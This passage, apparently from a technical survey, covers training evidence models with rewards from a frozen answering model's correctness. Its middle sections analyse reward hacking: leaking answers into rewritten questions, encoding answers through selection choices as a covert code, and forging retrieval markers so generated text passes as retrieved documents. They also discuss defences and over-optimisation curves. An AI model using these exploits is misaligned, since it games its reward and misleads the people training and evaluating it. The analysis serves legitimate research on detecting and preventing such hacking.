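A later experiment on document search also changed the size of the answering model. In *QAgent*, Jiang, Shen and colleagues (2025) first trained Qwen2.5-3B to search and answer by itself. In a second stage, they rewarded it when a frozen answering model could answer correctly from the documents it had found. They added half a point if the right answer appeared anywhere in its transcript. They ran this stage once with a 3-billion-parameter answering model and once with a 7-billion-parameter one.

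The larger answering model gave higher and steadier rewards, which Jiang, Shen and colleagues attribute to its richer internal knowledge, but training with the smaller one produced the better searcher. The table shows the average percentage of correct answers on five question sets, where an answer counts as correct if it contains the known answer.

| Training of the searcher | 3B model answers the test | 7B model answers the test |
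| --- | --- | --- |
| First stage only | 26.6 | 29.8 |
| Second stage with the 3B model's rewards | 29.2 | 31.9 |
| Second stage with the 7B model's rewards | 27.1 | 30.2 |

Training with the 3B model's rewards added more than two points, while training with the 7B model's added about half a point. The searcher trained with the 3B model was better even when the 7B model answered the test questions, so its advantage didn't come from having the same answering model in training and testing. Choosing between the two runs by their rewards would have meant picking the worse searcher.

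The 3B and 7B models reacted almost equally to better documents on the test questions. Replacing ordinary search results with the best searcher's documents raised the 3B model's accuracy by 5.4 points and the 7B model's by 5.3, even though the 7B model already knew more of the answers, with a closed-book accuracy of 20.8% against 17.0%. A difference in sensitivity could still explain the earlier result, because the two may have differed more on the training questions, where the relevant comparison is between the searcher's own attempts.

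Jiang, Shen and colleagues offer two other explanations. The small model's erratic answers may have kept the searcher from fitting the reward too closely, and documents that let a small model answer are probably sufficient. Both are plausible, but the experiment doesn't separate them. The 3B-trained searcher's lead in word overlap (F1) was also modest, at 1.6 points when the 3B model answered and 0.7 when the 7B model did.

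### BAR-RAG looks for evidence that works half the time

BAR-RAG, the system in *Rethinking the Reranker*, uses the answering model's success rate differently. For each question, its selector draws eight sets of five passages from 25 search results, and a frozen answering model answers ten times from each set. If p is the share of right answers and c the target, the main part of the reward is

boundary reward = min(p/c, (1 − p)/(1 − c)).

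The target is for the answering model to be right half the time. A set of passages that produces five right answers out of ten gets a reward of 1, a set that produces nine gets 0.2, and a set that produces ten gets 0. There is also a small reward for relevance and a penalty for choosing the wrong number of passages.

The boundary reward is highest when the model answers correctly half the time, so it is not meant to find the best evidence. A passage stating plainly that the Iron Bridge opened in 1781 would let the model answer correctly every time and would earn nothing. The same passage could earn the full reward if it appeared among others suggesting 1779 and the model then answered wrongly half the time. When the model is right less than half the time, the boundary reward favours more helpful evidence, as an ordinary correctness reward does, but above that rate it favours less helpful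 evidence.

BAR-RAG trains its selector to find hard but solvable sets of documents, which give the answering model useful practice. It then freezes the selector and trains the answering model to answer from those sets. The two stages alternate for up to three rounds. In one example about an Argentine footballer, the selector kept the same two essential documents in every round but moved them further down the list and surrounded them with misleading ones. At test time, BAR-RAG discards the selector, and the trained model answers from ordinary search results.

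The reason for aiming at one half comes from group-relative training. Mahrooghi, Lotfi and Abbe (2026), in *Goldilocks RL*, show that with right-or-wrong rewards, the size of an update has an upper limit proportional to

√(p(1 − p)),

where p is the trained model's chance of success. This is 0.5 at p = 0.5, 0.3 at p = 0.9 and about 0.1 at p = 0.99. Unanimous groups are also least likely at p = 0.5. But an upper limit doesn't guarantee a large update, and Mahrooghi and colleagues present the analysis as a simplified intuition.

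BAR-RAG raised Qwen2.5-7B's average on seven question sets from 26.9% to 39.1%, while ordinary fine-tuning on questions with search results reached 31.8%. Removing one component at a time suggests that the selector accounts for a small part of BAR-RAG's gain. The table shows the average over three of the sets.

| Version | Average accuracy (%) |
| --- | --- |
| Full method | 44.2 |
| No selector, so the model trains on ordinary search results | 42.2 |
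| Selector without the boundary reward | 40.2 |
| Selector trained on unfiltered questions | 35.6 |

Using hard but solvable evidence instead of ordinary search results raised the score by two points. On HotpotQA, however, the full method scored 38.8%, below the 41.9% of the version without a selector. Most of the gain over an untrained model therefore seems to come from training the answering model by reinforcement learning rather than from selecting the evidence.

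The question filter mattered much more. It removes questions that the answering model nearly always or nearly never gets right, and it applies only to the selector's training. Without the filter, using the selector was more than six points worse than using no selector, so a reward that carries little information can evidently hurt performance as well as waste computation.

The trained model depended on its evidence. When the researchers removed the documents it had cited, its accuracy on Natural Questions fell from 46.9% to 20.4%. By the formula above, about 23 answers per set are enough to detect a gap that large. The researchers didn't report results from the same test on the model before training, so it is unclear whether BAR-RAG made it more sensitive to evidence.

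### Choosing the model, filtering questions or subtracting a baseline

Subtracting closed-book accuracy helps least with low sensitivity. If the strong model in the first table scores 0.87 with no evidence, the gains from good and poor evidence are 0.05 and 0.01. The first gain is five times the second, but the difference is still 0.04, which takes about 450 answers to detect. In group-relative training, the baseline cancels out. Closed-book accuracy is more useful for spotting questions that the model can answer from memory. A low closed-book score doesn't guarantee sensitivity, though, because a model too weak to use the evidence also scores low.

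Filtering can deal with both problems. s3's filter removed only questions that were too easy, whereas CapRL's also removed those that a model couldn't answer even with the image. BAR-RAG keeps a question if the average success rate over the eight sets is between 0.25 and 0.85 and the variance between the sets is above 0.02.

That last condition is the important one for training an evidence model, because a moderate success rate can hide a sensitivity of zero. An answering model that always guesses between two options is right half the time with any evidence. Unfortunately, BAR-RAG's threshold is too low to catch this. With ten answers per set, luck alone gives a variance of 0.5 × 0.5/10 = 0.025. A better filter would subtract the part due to luck:

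real variance between sets ≈ measured variance − p(1 − p)/K,

where p is the average success rate and K is the number of answers per set.

Measuring this takes many answers. BAR-RAG's settings imply 80 per question, or about seven million for its 87,925 training questions, and the results go out of date as the models change. Mahrooghi and colleagues avoid much of this work in maths training by having a small model, Qwen3-0.6B, read each question and predict how much the rewards will vary before the main model attempts it. The small model keeps learning from the main model's latest results. Across five models trained on a collection of over three million problems, this raised accuracy by 2.7 to 4.3 points over ordinary group-relative training with the same number of GPUs. These models answered the problems themselves, so for evidence training the small model would have to predict the variance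 between evidence sets instead.

Choosing a different answering model is simpler, and a smaller one is worth trying. A smaller model worked better in QAgent, and MAVEN improved a 30-billion-parameter model using probabilities from a 4-billion-parameter one. But smaller models have less stored knowledge and are often worse at using evidence too. The ideal model uses evidence well but can't answer the questions without it. With today's models, changing the questions is usually an easier way to achieve this than changing the model. Even a strong model depends on the evidence it receives when the questions are about recent events or private documents.

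Stronger models also make simple filters riskier. Suppose 30 of 1,000 questions have wrong answer keys, and a designer removes every question that the model gets right from memory. If the model can answer half of the other 970 from memory, questions with wrong keys make up about 6% of what is left. If it can answer 90%, they make up 24%, and on those questions the reward favours evidence for a false answer. A filter that also removes questions the model never gets right, even with good evidence, would remove most of these questions.

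New facts help less when the evidence consists of reasoning steps, because a strong prover can fill in a missing step even on a problem it has never seen. The designer therefore has to find harder problems or use a weaker prover.

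## How can the reward rise without better evidence?

An answering model that responds strongly to good evidence usually responds just as strongly to a plain statement of the answer. An evidence model can therefore earn the reward by writing the answer into the evidence, signalling the answer through its choice of evidence, or passing off its own text as a retrieved document. Each of these needs a separate defence, and stronger optimisation makes all of them more likely.

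### Writing the answer into the evidence

The evidence model can leak the answer most easily when it can solve the question itself. Testing the evidence on a held-out answering model doesn't detect the leak, because any model can copy an answer such as "1781" from the evidence.

*One Refiner to Unlock Them All* (Zhou, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) describes ReQueR, a system in which a 4-billion-parameter refiner rewrites a maths question and a frozen solver answers the new version. For example, given a question about the sum of the multiples of 3 between 100 and 200, the refiner asks for the sum of the series from 102 to 198 in steps of 3. This leaves the addition to the solver, but the refiner could also add "the answer is 4950", so the paper introduces a penalty for giving away the answer.

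The reward is

reward = correct − λ × leak,

where "correct" is 1 if the solver is right and 0 otherwise, and λ is 1. "Leak" is 1 if

PPL(answer | original question) / PPL(answer | rewritten question) > 5

and 0 otherwise. PPL is *perplexity*, the inverse of the average probability (a geometric mean) that a scoring model gives each token of the known answer. If the answer is a single token, the penalty applies when the rewriting makes it more than five times as likely. A right answer obtained through a leak then earns 1 − 1 = 0, the same as a wrong answer.

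The scoring model reads the answer straight after the question, without reasoning first. This is a sensible way to separate help from leakage in maths, because a clearer question should improve the solver's reasoning without making the answer obvious at a glance, as a leak would.

Zhou and colleagues tested the check on rewritten questions, some of which contained leaks they had inserted. With a threshold of 4, it caught 87.3% of the leaks, and 96.7% of the rewrites it flagged contained one. If half the rewrites contained leaks, it wrongly flagged about 3% of those without them. Training used a threshold of 5, which can only lower that figure. But a refiner trained against the check might find leaks that are harder to catch. For example, it could solve the problem and write the answer as a long multiplication, which a solver can work out but a scoring model can't predict immediately.

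The table shows how much the penalty improved the percentage of right answers. GSM-Plus is a set of school maths problems.

| Solver and test | Original question | Refiner trained without the penalty | Full ReQueR |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Qwen3-0.6B, MATH-500 | 49.1 | 53.8 | 54.4 |
| Qwen3-0.6B, GSM-Plus | 45.3 | 59.4 | 61.6 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, MATH-500 | 46.1 | 53.3 | 54.0 |
| Llama-3.1-8B, GSM-Plus | 67.2 | 70.1 | 71.8 |
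| Qwen2.5-72B, MATH-500 | 76.7 | 81.2 | 83.0 |
| Qwen2.5-72B, GSM-Plus | 81.8 | 83.8 | 85.4 |

The penalty added about 1.4 points on average, out of a total improvement of 7.3. Zhou and colleagues warn that leaking leads to catastrophic failure with new solvers, but the refiner trained without the penalty still helped all three solvers, two of which took no part in training. They also report that without the penalty, validation accuracy rose early in training and declined late, so the harm from leaking might grow with longer training.

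Leaks were probably uncommon even without the penalty. Qwen3-1.7B scores 64.2% on MATH-500 by itself, and the 4-billion-parameter refiner should be able to do at least as well. If the refiner had passed on its own answers to most questions, the smallest solver should have scored well above 53.8%. The experiment is therefore a fairly mild test of the penalty.

### The leak penalty can punish good evidence

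One of the leaks that Zhou and colleagues used as a test is for a problem that asks how many real solutions p(p(x)) = 0 has, where p(x) = x³ − 3x + 1. The leaked text says that p has three real roots, which give 3 + 3 + 1 = 7 solutions. It outlines a correct solution, but it makes the answer about 20 times as predictable and gets the same penalty as "the answer is seven". That penalty is right for a refiner, whose job is only to clarify the question, but it would be wrong for a model that writes explanations, because a good explanation also ends by making the answer obvious.

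The penalty would be even less suitable for retrieved passages. Suppose an answering model gives "1781" a probability of 0.05 without evidence and 0.90 after reading a passage containing the opening date of the Iron Bridge. The ratio is 18, so the penalty cancels the reward. The penalty is more likely to apply when the passage is better and when the model's probability without evidence is lower.

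It also misses some obvious leaks. Perplexity can't fall below 1, so the ratio can never exceed the perplexity of the answer before rewriting. On a multiple-choice question with four equally likely options, that perplexity is 4, so even adding "the answer is B" can't raise the ratio to the threshold of 5. Zhou and colleagues' example of an honest rewrite that escapes the penalty rephrases "What is 1+1?", but the original perplexity there is 1.26, so no rewrite could have triggered the penalty. Longer answers also get more leeway because perplexity is an average per token, so a three-token answer has to become 125 times as likely to reach the threshold.

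Preventing leaks may work better than detecting them. s3's answering model never sees anything the searcher wrote, and CapRL's captioner never sees the questions. When the evidence model has to both see the question and write, designers can choose problems that this model is unlikely to solve. In *Beyond Repeated Sampling*, Labiad, Kowalski and colleagues (2026) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write up to ten hints per maths problem for a frozen 32-billion-parameter solver. They trained it only on problems that the solver got right in fewer than 5% of 128 attempts, so the smaller model probably had few right answers to leak. On 1,000 other hard problems, the share that the solver got right at least once in 128 attempts rose from 19.0% to 39.2% with hints.

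A model that can't solve a problem can still guess the answer. Labiad and colleagues considered two rewards, one of which is 1 if any attempt based on any hint succeeds. A list of ten possible answers could earn that reward as easily as ten ideas could. The hints also helped a solver from another model family, but that doesn't rule out guessing, because a list of guesses that included the right answer would help too. Labiad and colleagues analysed leakage separately.

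### Signalling the answer through the selection

A model that only selects text can't write out the answer, but its choice of text can still convey it. Suppose an evidence model reads a whole beer review and picks one token, and an answering model has to tell from that token whether the review is positive. Every review contains commas and full stops, so if the two models train together, they can develop a code in which a comma means "positive" and a full stop means "negative". If the evidence model classifies 95% of reviews correctly, the answering model will also be right 95% of the time, even though it sees only a punctuation mark.

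Penalties for long or broken-up selections, like those Lei and colleagues used in 2016, favor this code because a single comma is as short as a selection can be. Larger selections can carry more information. For example, there are 1,140 ways to choose three passages from twenty, enough to give each of a thousand answers its own combination.

*Rethinking Cooperative Rationalization* (Yu, Chang and colleagues, 2019) addresses this by adding a third network, which tries to predict the label from the words the selector left out, and training the selector to make that difficult. In the beer example, the third network could predict the label from left-out words such as "delicious" or "undrinkable", so the selector would have to pick those words instead. This defence ensures that the selection includes the informative words, but it doesn't stop the selector from adding a code as well. It also suits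 search results poorly, because if five of twenty passages each give the answer, the selector has to pick all five, even though one would do.

In *Have We Learned to Explain?* (2021), Jethani, Sudarshan and colleagues showed that several popular methods can encode predictions in their selections when the selector and the predictor are trained together. To address this, they train the predictor on randomly selected parts of the input. Random selections contain commas from positive and negative reviews equally often, so the predictor learns that a comma doesn't indicate whether a review is positive. If it then receives the selector's commas and full stops, its accuracy falls to 50%, which reveals that the selector was using a code.

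Puli, Nguyen and Ranganath (2024) showed in *Explanations that Reveal All Through the Definition of Encoding* that this test isn't always reliable. They define a selection as encoding the answer if the fact that the model chose it reveals more about the answer than its contents do. They proved that existing tests, including the one from 2021, can rank a selection that encodes the answer above one that doesn't, and they proposed a test that ranks them correctly. When they asked a language model to select words that explained the sentiment of a text, its selections encoded the label even though they had instructed it to avoid this.

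Freezing the answering model prevents a shared code, but a selector can still exploit the model's tendencies. Suppose the question is when the Iron Bridge opened, and the answering model tends to repeat whatever year it reads. A selector that can already produce the answer, 1781, could pick a passage saying that William Herschel discovered Uranus in 1781. The answering model would then answer correctly from a genuine passage that doesn't mention the bridge. A held-out answering model would reveal the problem only if it didn't have the same tendency.

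### Passing off generated text as retrieved text

Search agents often keep their own writing and the documents they retrieve in one transcript, with markers around each document. If the reward program finds documents by looking for the markers, an agent can write the markers itself and put the answer between them. Some rewards count answers outside the markers too. QAgent, for example, adds half a point if the right answer appears anywhere in the transcript, which could also reward the searcher's own guesses.

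Liu, Xu and colleagues (2026), in *SEEDS*, describe a way to check where the text came from. Their search agent sees a short preview of each search result and decides which documents to open in full. During training, it earns 1 for a right final answer and a smaller bonus based on the documents it opened:

- plus 0.15 for each useful document the first time it opens it
- minus 0.05 for each useless document it opens
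- minus 0.15 for each useful document it saw in a preview but never opened, if its final answer is wrong

The total bonus stays between −0.6 and 0.6. For Natural Questions, a document counts as useful if it contains the known answer, so an invented document that contains it would also count.

To prevent this, the software that runs the searches records which parts of the transcript it inserted, and the reward program reads documents only from those parts. The program also compares the documents it finds with the agent's accepted requests to open documents. If they don't match, the agent loses the bonus but keeps any reward for a right answer. The agent answers the questions itself, but the same check would work with a separate answering model.

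The leak penalty estimates from probabilities whether something improper happened, whereas this check uses a record of who wrote what. If the software keeps that record correctly, an invented document can't earn the bonus. Training raised the average exact-match score from 37.1% to 39.3%, but the reported results don't separate the check's effect from that of the rest of the method.

A real document can still be poor evidence. The agent can put a guess into its search query and retrieve real documents that contain the guess. The passage about Uranus would count as useful for the question about the bridge. Liu, Xu and colleagues acknowledge that matching the answer's text can count unrelated mentions.

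The bonus also encourages the agent to open documents even when they are unlikely to be useful. Opening a document raises the expected bonus if its chance of being useful is above 25%, the point where the expected gain (0.15 × 0.25) equals the expected loss (0.05 × 0.75). During training, the number of documents opened per question rose from 1.30 to 2.34, then fell to 2.12. The share of opened documents that were useful rose from 32% to 43% on Natural Questions and from 35% to 46% on HotpotQA. The agent got better at choosing documents, but it also raised its bonus by opening more of them.

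### Why stronger optimisation widens the gap

Optimisation favours whatever scores highest, including outputs that score well for the wrong reason. If these outputs are rare, mild selection seldom picks them, but they turn up more often as selection gets stronger. This is *over-optimisation*, in which the proxy reward keeps rising while progress towards the real goal slows or reverses.

The simplest case is *best-of-n* selection, which draws n outputs and keeps the one with the highest score. To measure the selection pressure, rank all possible outputs by score and let u be an output's position in the ranking, from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The winner's position then has the density n × uⁿ⁻¹. The KL divergence between the selected outputs and ordinary ones is

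∫ n uⁿ⁻¹ log(n uⁿ⁻¹) du = log n − (n − 1)/n,

with the integral running from 0 to 1. For n = 8 this is 1.20 *nats*, the unit that goes with natural logarithms. If several outputs tie, the selection changes less, so in general the formula gives an upper bound.

A right-or-wrong reward often gives several evidence sets the same score. If 75% of sets lead to a right answer, picking a successful one changes the distribution of evidence sets by at most log(1/0.75) = 0.29 nats, however many sets the designer draws. A likelihood reward would apply more selection pressure because it would also rank the successful sets. Limits on a single round of selection don't apply to group-relative training, where thousands of updates can move a model much further.

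An invented example shows how the gap between score and true quality grows. Suppose 2% of evidence sets leak the answer and score 1, although their true quality is 0. The other 98% have scores equal to their true quality, which is spread evenly between 0 and 1.

| Sets drawn | Upper bound on KL (nats) | Chance that a leak wins | Average score | Average true quality |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
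| 1 | 0 | 2% | 0.51 | 0.49 |
| 8 | 1.20 | 15% | 0.91 | 0.76 |
| 16 | 1.84 | 28% | 0.96 | 0.68 |
| 64 | 3.17 | 73% | 1.00 | 0.27 |

Selecting from more sets improves the evidence up to about eight sets, because the benefit of finding better honest evidence outweighs the harm from the occasional leak. Beyond that, the quality of the evidence falls while the score keeps rising.

Gao, Schulman and Hilton measured this pattern in 2022, in *Scaling Laws for Reward Model Overoptimization*. They treated the ratings of one large reward model as the true goal and trained smaller proxy models to imitate them. With d as the square root of the KL divergence, the true reward under best-of-n selection followed

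d × (α − β × d),

where α and β depend on the proxy. This rises until d = α/(2β) and then falls. Reinforcement learning followed a similar curve, with log d in place of the d inside the brackets.

Khalaf, Mayrink Verdun and colleagues (2025), in *Inference-Time Reward Hacking in Large Language Models*, found the same rise and fall when they used proxies to choose among a model's finished outputs. The proxies were small reward models trained on preference labels, and in some runs a quarter of those labels were wrong. Each prompt had 12,600 responses. In some cases the true reward peaked and then declined as n, the number of responses to choose from, grew. In others the proxy conflicted with the true reward from the start, so any selection lowered the true reward.

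They also present a theorem that, as n grows, the average true reward either moves in one direction or turns exactly once. They call this the inevitability of reward hacking, but the theorem also allows the true reward to keep improving indefinitely. It is stated for any bounded true reward, which is too general. If the top-scoring 0.01% of outputs in the invented example were genuinely perfect, average quality would rise, fall and then rise again at very large n. For best-of-n, the claim holds if true quality rises and then falls at most once as the proxy score increases.

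The HedgeTune defence uses a sample of outputs with both proxy and true scores to estimate where the true reward peaks. The designer then draws that many outputs, or uses a softer rule that picks output i with probability proportional to exp(λ × scoreᵢ), where a smaller λ means weaker selection. When the proxy was wrong about only the top 5% of responses, the softer rule improved the true reward by about 10% over ordinary best-of-n once n reached about 50. Using HedgeTune for evidence would require ratings of a sample of evidence sets, from people or another trusted source, for qualities such as truth and sufficiency.

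These studies used reward models that imitate preferences, so their curves may not apply to a reward based on correct answers. The late decline in ReQueR without its leak penalty is closer to that case, and so is Tang and colleagues' finding that captions became less correct while a CapRL-style reward kept rising.

### Perception-R1 and the effect of a weak judge

*Perception-R1* provides more evidence that a proxy reward can rise without a detectable improvement in the underlying skill. Xiao, Xu and colleagues (2025) first trained the vision model Qwen2.5-VL-7B on geometry problems with a substantial reward only for right answers. They compared how well the model read the image in 50 test problems before and after training. The result changed on only six problems, four in one direction and two in the other, which is no detectable improvement (p = 0.69), though 50 problems are too few to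 rule out a moderate one.

Xiao and colleagues then added a reward for perception. For each training problem, they had a list of facts about the diagram, such as the length of a line, and the reward was the share of these facts that a judge model found in the response. On the same 50 problems, the image reading now changed on twelve, ten in one direction and two in the other (p = 0.04), which they count as a substantial improvement.

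The benefit depended on the judge. With weaker judges, the perception reward rose quickly and levelled off early, but the trained model did worse on tests. The table gives accuracy on two sets of maths problems with images.

| Training | MathVerse | MathVision |
| --- | --- | --- |
| None | 47.4 | 25.1 |
| No perception reward | 53.0 | 27.6 |
| Perception reward from a 7B judge | 46.1 | 24.2 |
| Full method | 54.3 | 28.6 |

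With the 7-billion-parameter judge, accuracy fell below that of the untrained model, so the perception reward more than cancelled the benefit of rewarding right answers. Xiao and colleagues attribute this to severe reward hacking. One possible reason is that the reward counted the facts the judge found but subtracted nothing for false statements. The perception reward also made responses more repetitive, so the researchers added a separate penalty for repetition.

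This result bears only indirectly on rewarding evidence by whether another model answers correctly. The perception reward came from a judge that compared a response with a list of facts, and no second model had to answer a question using the response. A judge may accept a false description that would lead an answering model to the wrong answer. The trained model also answered the test questions itself, so its lower accuracy could reflect worse reasoning rather than worse descriptions.

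## When does a right answer say little about the evidence?

An answering model can be right even when the evidence is poor, because it may guess, have memorized the answer, or correct a mistake in the evidence. It can also be wrong after receiving everything it needed. Both cases can mislead training, even if the evidence model isn't exploiting anything.

### Guessing

Suppose every question has four options and the answering model knows the right one 40% of the time. It guesses on the other 60% and is right on a quarter of those, so

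accuracy = 0.40 + 0.60 × 0.25 = 0.55.

Guesses account for 0.15/0.55, or 27%, of the right answers.

Guessing also hides part of the difference between good and poor evidence. Suppose good evidence lets the model know the answer 70% of the time and poor evidence 20% of the time. The last column of the table shows how many answers it takes to tell the two apart, calculated with the earlier formula.

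| Answer format | Accuracy with good evidence | Accuracy with poor evidence | Answers needed per evidence set |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Open, so guesses almost never succeed | 0.70 | 0.20 | about 6 |
| Four options | 0.775 | 0.40 | about 12 |
| Yes or no | 0.85 | 0.60 | about 24 |

Multiple-choice answers are easy to check, but with four options the designer needs about twice as many of them for the same certainty.

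Guesses are also not always random. A model may learn which option is right most often in its training data and choose it when unsure. Wang, Pham and colleagues (2026), in *Detecting and Suppressing Reward Hacking with Gradient Fingerprints*, rewarded a model for right answers on 1,000 multiple-choice logic problems. Its accuracy rose steeply on the training problems but stagnated or fluctuated on test problems. The researchers attribute this to guessing among few options, although a model that had memorised the 1,000 answers would produce the same curves.

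They also built a detector for right answers that rest on bad reasoning. For each piece of reasoning, it computes how the model's parameters would have to change to make that text more likely, then sorts the results into two clusters. A strong language model, standing in for a human expert, labels the clusters after reading 16 examples from each. On the logic problems, the detector reached an F1 of about 80, compared with about 60 for the next best method. GPT-5 supplied the reference verdicts, so these scores measure agreement with another model's opinion. When training a model to provide evidence, shuffling the answer options, as CapRL does, is a simpler way to stop a preference for one position from earning rewards.

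### Reasoning steps that another model repairs

When the evidence is a reasoning step, the answering model can ignore it, or notice that it is wrong and fix it. This became a practical problem with *Math-Shepherd* (2023), in which Wang, Li and colleagues found a way to label the steps of a maths solution without human annotators:

1. A model writes a solution to a problem whose answer is known.
2. A program cuts the solution off after each step and gives the beginning to a *completer*, another model that tries several times to finish it.
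3. The step's soft label is the share of attempts that reach the known answer. Its hard label is 1 if any attempt does and 0 otherwise.
4. A verifier learns to predict these labels, and then rewards steps in training or picks the best of several solutions.

The method worked. Step-by-step training with the verifier raised the language model Mistral-7B from 28.6% to 33.0% on MATH, a set of competition problems.

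But the labels measure whether the completer can still succeed, not whether the step is correct. Suppose a step contains an error that the completer repairs in 10% of its attempts. With eight attempts, the hard label marks the step as good with probability 1 − 0.9⁸, or 57%. If another step is correct but the problem is so hard that the completer solves it in only 10% of its attempts, the hard label marks that step as bad with probability 0.9⁸, or 43%. The soft label averages 0.1 for both steps.

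More attempts do not help, because they make the hard label more likely to accept the wrong step and bring both soft labels closer to 0.1. Subtracting the completer's success rate before the step, as Setlur and colleagues do with their prover, would distinguish a step that lowered the rate from 60% to 10% from one that left it at 10%. It would still not penalise an error that the completer always repairs.

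In *The Lessons of Developing Process Reward Models in Mathematical Reasoning*, Zhang, Zheng and colleagues (2025) trained verifiers on completion labels, human annotators' labels and a judge model's labels. They tested the verifiers on ProcessBench, which measures whether they can find the first wrong step in a solution. Human labels produced the best verifier, even though that dataset was the smallest, followed by the judge model's labels and then completion labels. A verifier trained on human labels scored 56.5, compared with 28.9 for one trained on Math-Shepherd's labels.

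The verifiers trained on completions no longer looked worse when each verifier picked the best of eight solutions and only the final answer was checked. Solutions with right answers and wrong steps explain much of this discrepancy, because a verifier that tolerates them is not marked down when only final answers count. Among right answers from one 7-billion-parameter maths model, about 5% had a flawed step on school problems, compared with over 40% on the hardest olympiad set.

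To fix this, they kept a solution for training only if the completion labels and a judge model agreed on where the first error was. This filter discarded about 60% of the data, and the final 7-billion-parameter verifier scored 73.5 on ProcessBench. The two labelling methods fail for different reasons, so agreement between them is informative. But they also agree when both overlook a subtle error, and the filter lets those solutions through.

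### Shortcuts in newer models

Models still give right answers with poor support, even as they have improved. Ren, Zhai and colleagues (2026), in *Right Answer, Wrong Method*, looked for solutions in which the answer is right but a shortcut replaces the step the problem was meant to test. A model might try numbers until one fits, generalise from a few cases, or recall a likely answer and check only that it is compatible with the question. The share of such solutions rose from 2.2% on common maths problems to 28.3% on olympiad problems and 37.4% on Humanity's Last Exam, a collection of very hard questions written by experts. Across the frontier models they tested, shortcuts accounted for 8.2% to 44.1% of the answers credited as right.

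A panel of language models made these judgements, and Ren and colleagues tested it on 300 solutions labelled by specialists with doctorates. The panel agreed with the specialists 75% of the time. It found only 61% of the shortcuts they had identified, and the numbers imply that about a third of the solutions it flagged were sound according to the specialists. These errors nearly cancelled out, so the panel flagged 32.4% of solutions and the specialists 35.2%. Ren and colleagues call their figures lower bounds because the panel missed shortcuts, but this is too confident. With false alarms as well, the rate for any one model could be too high or too low.

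Some shortcuts still support the answer. One problem asks for six consecutive primes whose product is a given 32-digit number. The model estimated how large they must be, tried the primes in that range, and found six that gave the right product. Ren and colleagues count this as a shortcut because it skips the intended number theory. But a number has only one prime factorisation, so the multiplication proves the answer to anyone given this solution as evidence. So the share of right answers that lack adequate support is probably lower than the share that depart from the intended method.

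They also told a model to avoid shortcuts and to abstain when it had no valid derivation. On a set of difficult maths problems, its accuracy fell from 50.6% to 37.3%, while the share of answers that were both right and free of shortcuts fell from 41.2% to 35.2%. Shortcuts therefore accounted for 6% of right answers, down from 19%, but the model also gave up on some problems it could have solved properly.

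In all these experiments, one model wrote both the solution and the answer. If a separate model gives the answer instead, and can copy it from a finished solution, a careful derivation and a lucky guess get the same reward.

### Wrong answers despite good evidence

The opposite error is to give good evidence a low reward because the answering model made a mistake. Suppose a user told a chat assistant in March that she lived in Leeds and in June that she had moved to York. The evidence includes both statements with their dates, but the answering model still answers that she lives in Leeds. A right-or-wrong reward gives this evidence 0, the same as evidence that left out the move to York.

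Yin, Tang and Wu (2026), in *DeferMem*, try to attribute wrong answers to the correct cause. Their system answers questions about long conversation histories. It retrieves a broad set of messages, most of them irrelevant. The evidence model, based on Llama-3.1-8B, then selects the useful messages and rewrites each as a short statement that makes sense by itself. GPT-4o-mini answers from those statements.

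The reward has eight parts, which check four things:

- whether the output has the right format
- whether the evidence model selected the messages that the dataset marks as supporting the answer, and few others
- whether the statements are faithful to those messages and understandable without them
- whether the answering model was right or, if it was wrong, whether the statements were nevertheless sufficient for a right answer

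A judge model that knows the correct answer decides the last point, so good evidence can still earn credit when the answering model fails.

The need for this is clear from how Yin and colleagues sorted the trained system's results on two benchmarks.

| Outcome (% of questions) | LoCoMo | LongMemEval-S |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Right answer | 89.9 | 70.0 |
| Retrieval missed a needed message | 0.1 | 2.2 |
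| Evidence at fault | 5.5 | 14.2 |
| Answering model at fault | 2.4 | 10.4 |
| Problem with the format or the evaluation | 2.1 | 3.2 |

The answering model caused about a quarter of the failures on LoCoMo and a third on LongMemEval-S. A reward based only on right answers would have counted all of these as failures of the evidence.

Yin and colleagues also trained versions without some of the rewards. The table gives the percentage of right answers.

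| Version | LoCoMo | LongMemEval-S |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Full reward | 89.9 | 70.0 |
| Without the rewards for a right answer or sufficient evidence | 84.4 | 66.0 |
| Without the rewards for faithful, self-contained statements | 87.5 | 64.2 |
| Without the rewards for selecting the marked messages | 47.0 | 8.2 |
| Each reward withheld until the evidence passes the earlier checks | 85.8 | 62.6 |

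The second row is the relevant one, but it supports the method only loosely. That version lost both the reward for right answers and the judge's check on sufficiency, so we can't tell how much of the drop of four to five and a half points came from losing the check. On LongMemEval-S, which has 500 questions, the drop is 20 questions.

With the version in the fourth row, which was trained without the selection rewards, 8.2% of answers were right, compared with 52.2% with the untrained evidence model. DeferMem's training algorithm uses the answer reward to adjust only how the evidence model writes its statements, and uses other rewards to adjust what it selects. Without those other rewards, the model had almost nothing to teach it which messages were useful. The low score is therefore little evidence that the answer reward would fail to teach selection in systems that apply it to selection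 directly.

Asking a judge whether the evidence is sufficient also brings back some of the problems with judge models. Because this judge knows the answer, it may accept a vague statement from which a reader who didn't know the answer could not work it out. One way to check is to give the same statements to several other answering models. If they all fail, the evidence is probably insufficient, even if the judge accepted it.

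### Deleting the retrieved text

A model can also answer correctly without using the good evidence it was given. The most direct test is to remove the evidence and see whether the answer changes. With a separate answering model, comparing its results with and without evidence already tests this on average. The test is harder with a search agent, which mixes its own reasoning with the documents it finds.

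In *Search-G1*, Cheng, Ma and colleagues (2026) test each right answer from such an agent for two properties. The first is *closed-book sufficiency*, whether the agent would have been right without searching, which they test by disabling search and asking the question again. The second is *evidence reliance*, whether the answer depends on the retrieved documents. To test this, they stop the agent just before it answers, delete the documents, and keep the question, the search queries and the reasoning so far. If the agent now gives a different answer, they count the original as relying on the documents. Deleting all the documents at once avoids the problem that leave-one-out credit has with duplicates, but it does not identify which document mattered.

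Repeating these tests for every answer in training would take a lot of computation. Cheng and colleagues instead run them on 300 questions and train two small predictors to estimate the results from the agent's internal activations. Let b be the predicted chance that the agent would be right without searching, and d the predicted chance that deletion would change the answer. Right answers then earn

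- 1 + λ × d × (1 − b) if the agent searched, minus a small cost if it searched more than once
- 1 + α × b if it answered directly.

The weights are λ and α, and wrong answers always get a lower reward than right ones. With both weights at 0.5, a direct answer to a question the agent probably knows (b = 0.9) gets a reward of 1.45, while an answer that follows one search but barely depends on the documents (d = 0.2) gets 1.01. On a question the agent probably doesn't know (b = 0.1), an answer that depends heavily on the documents (d = 0.9) gets 1.41, and a lucky direct answer gets 1.05.

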